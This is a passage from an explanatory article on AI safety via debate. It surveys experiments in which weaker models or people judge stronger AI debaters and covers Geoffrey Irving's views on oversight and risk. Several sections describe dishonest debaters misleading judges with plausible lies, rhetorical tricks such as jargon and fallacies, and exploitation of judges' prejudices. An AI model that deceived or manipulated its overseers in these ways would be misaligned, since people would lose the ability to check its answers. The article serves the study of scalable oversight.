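| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging for debate because training would reward persuasion, and a method that works only with unpersuasive debaters would fail as they improved.

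Khan and colleagues also found that letting human judges ask questions didn't improve their accuracy, which seems to contradict OpenAI's experience. A question about a story is probably harder to misunderstand than one about complexity classes. Still, Michael and colleagues found that the judge had misread the question in 17% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46% of those debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a problem that more skilled debaters might avoid.

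These experiments depend on the genuine quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a liar could make up a different story and the judge couldn't find out. The judge mainly lacks the text, and debate supplies the important parts of it. A model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story and 76% through debate. Supervising a more capable AI system may be harder, because a person could have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

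### When nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this difference on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

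Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also had the judges answer without help. When the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest did better with debate than alone, though giving them the article worked better still. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and the weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than when they answered alone.

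In another comparison, the consultant argued for the answer it thought was right, and judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When a debater chose its answer the same way but an opponent argued against it, judges caught far more of the wrong choices, though they also rejected some right ones. This matters for training because a judge who approves a system's mistakes will reinforce them.

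Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this use in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They gave models 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from coloured grids. One model proposed a solution, another acted as critic and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. That verdict could serve as the reward in training. In the comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge saw the full problem in both setups, and no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

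Debate produced better verdicts in three of five pairings of models and showed no effect in the other two. The researchers scored correct and incorrect solutions separately and averaged the two scores, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. On the puzzles, debate added 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. On programming, it added 14.0 points for a pairing of two Qwen models, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt.

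The judge's own skill at the tasks didn't predict which pairings would gain. In the pairings that gained, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the others, the judge did its own checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

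Further rounds added nothing. In the pairings that gained, a single criticism produced the same verdict as a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant benefit from three rounds over one. These results fit poorly with the theory that each added round lets the judge settle harder questions. However, none of these debaters had trained for the game, and practice might teach them to use later rounds better. In the 2026 training experiment with Gemini, a rebuttal did help when the judge was weak.

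Another response is to have the experts collaborate instead of compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two expert models disagreed and exactly one was right. In their version of debate, each expert defended its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the experts looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

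| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each expert | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |

Debate did poorly here. One of the two experts was right on every question, so a judge could have scored 50% by choosing between them at random. Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judges and question sets, but always trusting the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%. Collaboration's advantage also depended on having a weak judge, and somewhat stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

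Collaboration also leaves the judge with little to do. The experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and warn that even honest experts can agree on a wrong answer. Irving and his co-authors had rejected a shared reward in 2018 partly because debaters might tell matching lies, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would not catch them.

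## The résumé with a changed name: biased judges and the case for social science

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving called human flaws the most important reason to worry about debate. His example was a study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. They gave otherwise identical résumés a name that sounded either white or African American. Employers responded significantly more often to the résumés with white-sounding names.

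Irving thinks a debater could correct this bias by telling the judge to ignore the name and look at education or experience. He considers this an advantage over amplification. In amplification, people who don't want to be racist could split a question about a candidate into smaller questions and still give a biased answer to each one, because none of them thinks to ask whether the name is affecting them. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to raise that question because it might win the game.

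The study also suggests a way to test debate on a question of value. Nobody has an answer key for whom to hire, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. Suppose judges read debates about 100 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, and would call back 40 of the applicants with white-sounding names and 30 of the others. At least ten of those verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which candidates deserved a call. If the gap is smaller than for judges who read no debate, debate has helped. The test is only partial, because a judge who rejects everyone passes it. Judges would also know they were in an experiment, which Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers did not.

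Debate could also make the gap wider. A debater arguing against a candidate could use the name to make the judge uneasy without mentioning race, and Irving would count such a win as a failure of the method. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, his 2019 article with Askell, describes a similar danger, in which an AI system learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language because judges find them more convincing that way. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a system that learned only from human verdicts might not distinguish truth from what people reward.

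A dishonest debater who knows about a judge's prejudice can exploit it, so it is hard to decide how much to tell the debaters about the judge. Irving advised revealing as much as possible in experiments. He said that if debate is safe only when strong systems know little about the judge, perhaps nobody should use it.

### Replacing the machines with people

In 2019, language models could not yet hold the debates Irving and Askell wanted to study, so they proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. This turns the question into a social science experiment with no machine learning. Nobody on the debate project at OpenAI had run such experiments, and their article is mainly an appeal to people who had.

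Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to be corrected would become less biased, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would become more so. Debate would then help above some threshold of ability and do harm below it. They called this only an intuition, and warned that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even good judges would often fall below it. They did not know whether most people were above or below it.

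If ordinary people judged debates too poorly, the researchers could look for better judges. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. A short training course also improved ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still there a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. Experimenters can select judges only on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions without known answers, so the judges would also have to be good on unfamiliar subjects.

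Groups might also do better than individuals. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting therefore has its own threshold, since it helps only when each judge is right more than half the time.

A useful experiment has to meet several requirements at once:

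| Requirement | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | They can't tell whether honesty won |
| The false answer is plausible | Honesty wins however weak the judge is |
| The debaters know more than the judge | The judge could just answer directly |
| A full proof is too long for the debate | One debater can settle the matter alone |
| The judge can check some facts | The debate is like arguing over a hidden coin toss |
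| Only the arguments can expose the liar | Judges react to a tone of voice that an AI would not have |

These requirements conflict. Psychologists have long studied how people misjudge gambles, such as a choice between a certain $2 and a gamble that pays $1 with 40% probability and $3 otherwise. The true answer is easy to establish, since the gamble is worth $2.20 on average, but an honest debater can show this in one line, which leaves the liar nothing to argue. Questions about ethical bias leave plenty to argue about but often have no agreed answer.

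An honest debater may win only because the liar is bad at lying. This objection made Irving and Askell distrust the games with the hidden photograph, and it applies to their whole plan. Experts in most fields have practised explaining the truth, not building a consistent false story. The experimenters could let debaters practise and keep the winners, but they would never know whether a better liar was still possible. They would also have to repeat the training whenever they changed the task. Irving and Askell also thought a failure of debate might be easier to believe than a success, because they expected alignment to get harder as AI systems become more capable.

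### Ten technologies and 507 judges

By October 2026, AI systems could act as the debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, María Victoria Carro and colleagues report five experiments with 507 people in all. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

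Each judge first said whether people had ever built supersonic aircraft, then picked one of the two statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each, and then the judge chose again. Judges were not allowed to look anything up.

The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. The number who were right rose from 38 to 53, because 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. In a separate group of 80, each person questioned a single AI adviser who defended one of the statements, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate group.

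| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of three people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

This is good evidence that debate can improve human judgment, but the judges were still not very accurate afterward. With only 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than tossing a coin. Part of the gain comes from low initial accuracy, since the researchers wrote the false statements to sound plausible. Among the 45 people who began with a wrong belief about the whole topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong after the debate.

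Voting did better. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact, and counting their votes gave 62.5%. Giving confident judges more weight raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room added nothing.

The AI judges are harder to compare with people, because they already knew most of the answers and had less to learn. Still, Gemma began with far more correct answers than the human judges and did much worse after the debate, so knowing a subject is evidently different from being able to judge an argument about it. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold the false belief about a topic and keep to it, but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Debate usually corrected few of these models and sometimes made them worse, though some may simply have been following the instruction to keep to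 their assigned view.

A panel of copies of one AI model is also a poor substitute for a jury. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a lone judge who was right switched to the other two's answer 26% of the time, while a lone judge who was wrong switched only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed on panels with a mixture of models and assigned personas.

The 2019 worry about unpractised liars also applies to these debaters. Developers train models like Claude to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues feared that two copies would drift towards agreement, so they required the liar to defend a false view of the whole topic. In the supersonic debate, the liar had to argue that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist, while the honest debater could point to Concorde. A system trained to win would probably choose a lie that was easier to defend. The debaters also didn't know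 what the judge believed, so the experiment doesn't show whether that information would help the honest debater or the liar more.

### Four tricks in a detective story

The other October study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), looked for the weakness that Irving feared. It had AI debaters argue about four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same facts and could not invent evidence. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

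In most debates, the researchers had one side use a trick: repeatedly returning to the facts it had stated first, padding its case with extra detail, relying on a logical fallacy such as a false choice between two options, or using legal and forensic jargon. The honest debater used the trick in half of these debates, and the dishonest debater used it in the other half.

People chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a trick and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average advantage of using a trick. The four tricks had similar estimated effects, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but each had too few judges for its effect to be statistically significant. The 8.6-point average is probably higher than the effect of a typical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick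 had already swayed at least one AI judge.

Only 30% of the people who read a debate with a trick could say which side had used it. These people chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%), so warning judges about tricks might not solve the problem. They may have become suspicious of the side that used the trick whether or not it was right.

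Judges did poorly even without tricks. They were right about 52% of the time across the whole study, and their accuracy was almost the same in debates where neither side used a trick. They were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order. However, the honest debater always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke second may have been harder to solve.

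The study confirms that a debate does not cancel out a judge's biases by itself, but it leaves open whether an honest debater can, which was Irving's original hope for the résumé. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the side that used the trick and left the opponent's words unchanged, so no debater said that the other was hiding a weak case behind jargon. Letting the opponent reply to the trick would be a much better test. The researchers also told the debaters to use tricks, so the study doesn't show how often training would produce them.

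Neither study asked about values. Carro and colleagues chose factual questions because they needed answers they could check, and a detective story also has one solution. The paired résumés would still make a good experiment, and they don't require the experimenters to know whom to hire.

### Winning by admitting ignorance

Irving did not expect people to be good judges of everything. If they disagree too much about a question or judge it too unreliably, he wanted the debate to end with the conclusion that nobody yet knows the answer, and a debater should be able to win by showing that. Debate might then work for a broad range of practical questions and leave questions about humanity's long-term future or the foundations of ethics for later.

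Irving applied the same caution to reflective equilibrium, the standard that debate is meant to approximate. When Perry asked whether someone who reasoned for a very long time might arrive at something horrible, Irving agreed that this was a real worry. He would not trust the process if it concluded that humanity should lock in its present values because they are so good. He hoped debaters could argue that such a decision was too dangerous to make.

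This works only if judges recognise the limits of their own judgment, and the October studies give conflicting evidence on whether they can. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In the detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A debater who honestly says that a question is still open will struggle against a confident opponent if the judge is confident too.

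Asking many people brings a different difficulty. Irving pointed out that a group can vote for two statements and against the conclusion that follows from them, even if every member is consistent. Suppose three people are considering an applicant:

| | The applicant has the right experience | Anyone with the right experience should get an interview | The applicant should get an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
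| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A debater who favours the applicant would want separate votes on the first two statements, while the opponent would want a single vote on the interview. The result depends on how the debaters put the question, even if nobody lies or reasons badly. This problem does not arise in the votes that Carro and colleagues counted, because each group judged only one statement.

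The alternative is to let each person reflect fully before anyone votes. Irving thought this could be disastrous if the process relied on the wrong person, since some people might reach terrible conclusions after reflecting. He expected the solution to be a mixture of the two, but he didn't know what that would look like, and he thought the question was partly a matter for policy.

### Is it safe to be slow?

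Leaving a question open is useful only if there is time to come back to it. Irving told Perry that he was making "a very strong assumption about the world" in thinking that humanity can safely take its time over certain decisions about ethics and its direction. The driver of a car with no brakes has to choose between left and right immediately, but Irving believed that people could deal with the immediate dangers before choosing what civilisation should do. His article with Askell calls inaction a fallback that is "hopefully safe", because it leaves the world as it would be without powerful AI. Perry objected that this holds only if people coordinate and have no incentive to go ahead alone, and Irving agreed.

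Irving has stayed close to this problem since. According to LawZero's profile *Geoffrey Irving*, he went on to lead the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. By 29 June 2026, when Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he had cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence, and was its chief scientist. He now thought that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, and he expected a "phase shift" when models pass human intelligence. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good, but afterwards models will increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors. If he is right, there may be little time to find out how well people judge.

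In October 2026 he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he does not claim the figure is precise. He argues that the main disagreements about AI safety will remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, and that development should be paused now.

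This is consistent with what he said in 2019. He assumed then that humanity could put off deciding what it ultimately wants, and a pause would help make that possible. But the essay treats delay as something people have to bring about, which was Perry's point about coordination. Irving told Reed that the agreement of probably fewer than ten people would be enough to slow AI down.
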